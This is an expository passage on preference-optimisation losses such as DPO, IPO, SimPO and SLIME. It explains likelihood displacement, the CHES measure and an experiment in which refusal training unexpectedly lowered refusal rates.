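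Razin and colleagues' explanation uses the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the inner product of the two is the token's logit, which determines its probability. They prove that the winner's probability can't fall if training changes only the unembeddings. Each token then has its own vector to adjust, so this is again the case of independent parameters.

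The problem arises because all tokens share the hidden embedding. Preference training moves it in the direction of the winner's unembedding minus the loser's. If unembeddings were single numbers measuring how negative a word is, "Yes" might be −1, "No" 1 and "Never" 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would then move the hidden embedding in the direction $1-2=-1$, towards "Yes". The logits would change in the proportions +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" would become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but if the three started at 20%, 60% and 20%, "No" would lose probability and "Yes" would gain it. Real unembeddings have many dimensions, but the same thing happens if subtracting the unembeddings of two similar words removes most of what they share.

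For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the winner's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This is the entanglement condition with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and replaces a set of coefficients with 1. In practice, these coefficients are mostly positive.

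CHES predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each subset with DPO. The winners' log-probabilities rose on the lowest-scoring subsets and fell further as the scores increased on the others. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the result. Results were similar with IPO and with a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

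Pairs with high scores often had longer losing responses, so Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised score, which divides $H_w\cdot H_l$ by $|y_w||y_l|$ and $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$ by $|y_w|^2$. The result is positive exactly when $H_w\cdot H_l/\lVert H_w\rVert^2$ exceeds $|y_l|/|y_w|$. This condition has the same form as the one for SimPO, so the score is a natural predictor for SimPO. However, Razin and colleagues used it only to filter data for DPO and IPO.

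Their theory covers more losses than their experiments do. The main results apply to any suitable convex function of the summed policy gap, including DPO, IPO and SLiC. In an appendix, they extend these results to supervised terms like CPO's and to unequal weights like SimPO's, and show that a larger weight on the winner helps its probability rise. SimPO gives the winner the larger weight when it is the shorter response. They leave ORPO to future work.

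### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Displacement can have serious consequences when both responses in a pair are good. Razin and colleagues tried to make the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, a judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. Since the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

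After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The data contained no examples meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models caused no displacement. The problem therefore depended on the pairs as well as the loss, and choosing pairs with clearly different responses solved it here. Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are common. DPO has improved many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

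### Later explanations and remedies

Training on many pairs adds another source of interference. Razin and colleagues show that training on one pair can lower the likelihood of another pair's winner even when their labels don't conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect, which it calls semantic spillover. An update on a single pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the winner. In training on many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests may cause displacement.

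Other recent work changes the objective. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that keep DPO tractable and stable. As of September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue. It questions whether every pair belongs in a DPO-style loss, and treats ambiguous pairs as comparisons that carry local information about a hidden objective.

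Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add protection for both responses to a loss without a reference model. With $\bar\Delta$ for the gap between average log-probabilities, their loss has three parts:

- a supervised term for the winner, with coefficient 0.1
- a penalty on improbable tokens in the loser, also with coefficient 0.1
- a preference term, $\max(0,\,1.5-\bar\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5(\bar\Delta-1)\big)$

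The preference term stops pushing once the gap reaches 1.5 nats per token. In the running example, if every token of the loser has a log-probability of −1.2, SLIME pushes the winner's average up with a factor of 1.32 and the loser's down with a factor of 1.16, a ratio of 1.14, compared with 1 for SimPO and 17.5 for full ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$. Early in training, the preference term is more than ten times as strong as SLIME's supervised term, so the supervised term can do little to prevent displacement, and any benefit must come mostly later.

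Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using LoRA and a single random seed. SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score among the trained versions of each model. With Gemma 3 4B it scored 6.15, against 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO, and removing SLIME's supervised term lowered its score to 5.21. On Arena-Hard, SLIME scored highest for two of the models, but DPO beat it by 11.1 to 9.7 on Llama 3.2 3B.

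Afanasyev and Iov also take SimPO's poor results as evidence that it made the preferred responses less likely. Gemma scored 7.6 on Arena-Hard before preference training and 0.7 after training with SimPO. But they report no log-probabilities, and they used one fixed setting for each loss across all three models, so poor tuning could also explain the drop.

### What equal losses leave undetermined

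A loss on the policy gap constrains the ratio between two probabilities but not their size. The gap is $\ln 3$ if the winner has probability 0.30, the loser 0.10 and all other responses together 0.60, and also if these probabilities are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. DPO, IPO and CPO's preference term have the same value for both policies. The supervised terms in CPO and ORPO favour the first policy, but they don't determine how the remaining probability is divided among the other responses.

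DPO uses the reference model's log-probabilities only for the responses in the dataset. Two reference models with the same gap on every training pair therefore give identical losses, even if one of them favours nonsense everywhere else. DPO's derivation applies the KL penalty to every response, but recovering the optimum of that penalised objective from pairs requires comparisons that link all possible responses, and real datasets often have only two responses per prompt. The rest of the distribution stays sensible largely because of the model that training starts from, usually an SFT model. Reference-free losses have that starting point too, which helps to explain why they can work without a KL penalty.

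The losses also differ in how their optima depend on which pairs are sampled. Suppose the label proportions match a Bradley–Terry model, comparisons link all responses and the policy can be any distribution. DPO's optimum then doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, because one policy minimises the loss on every pair at once. The optima of IPO and of SimPO with a positive $\gamma$ do depend on it, because their ideal gaps don't add up across pairs. In the earlier example with 75% majorities for A over B and for B over C, SimPO's fitted gap between A and C at $\gamma=1$ is 3.56 if A and C are never compared directly, and approaches 3.10 if such comparisons dominate the data. The effect is more drastic in the example from Chen and colleagues, where IPO doesn't favour the response that beats every other.

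With limited data, sampling matters for DPO too. One proposal is to draw the training responses from an approximation of the optimal policy, which DPO would need to count as maximum likelihood estimation. Zhao and colleagues do this by rejection sampling, ranking many responses to a prompt by reward and accepting each with probability $e^{(P-1)/\tau}$, where $P$ is its percentile and $\tau$ a temperature. At $\tau=0.5$, the best response is always accepted and a median one is accepted 37% of the time. In their ablations, this helped DPO but not LN-DPO, so the best way to build the pairs may depend on the loss.

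Finally, the optimiser's path matters because the logistic loss has no finite minimiser when each pair has a single label, so the trained policy depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Two exactly equal losses produce the same path if the starting point, data order and optimiser are also the same. Losses that only share an optimum, or only approach each other in a limit, can produce different paths. Adam also rescales each parameter's update separately, so the gradient overlap that determines whether the preferred response's probability falls becomes a weighted inner product, not the unweighted one above.

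### Why SimPO gains little from extra epochs

Zhao and colleagues note that Meng and colleagues also saw SimPO gain little from extra epochs, but give no explanation alongside the results.

The use of length-controlled win rates accounts for part of the contrast with DPO. SimPO's raw win rate rose by 3.4 points, but its answers became 7% longer, and the length correction removed most of that gain. DPO's raw win rate rose by 6.6 points. Tuning accounts for another part, because Zhao and colleagues retuned the hyperparameters for the three-epoch comparison. Before the retuning, DPO had reached 41.9% after three epochs, so about 1.8 points of its 5.7-point length-controlled gain may come from better settings.

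SimPO may also fit its training pairs sooner. With $\beta=10$ and a target of 0.3 nats per token, settings that Wu, Huang and colleagues used, a pair's weight falls from 0.95 at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of 0.5, so one epoch could be enough to fit many pairs. At $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, however, the weight at a gap of 0.5 is still 0.38, so this explanation works only for large $\beta$. Alternatively, later epochs may keep widening the gaps while lowering the winners' probabilities, which would improve the ranking of the training pairs without improving what the model writes.

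Length normalisation alone is an unlikely cause, since RainbowPO also divides by length and gained 3.6 points from the extra epochs. RainbowPO keeps part of the reference gap in its margin, but it also differs from SimPO in other ways. Recording the pair weights and the winners' average log-probabilities after each epoch would help distinguish the two remaining explanations. If SimPO finishes early, the weights should be small after the first epoch and the log-probabilities should level off, whereas the log-probabilities should keep falling if displacement is the cause.
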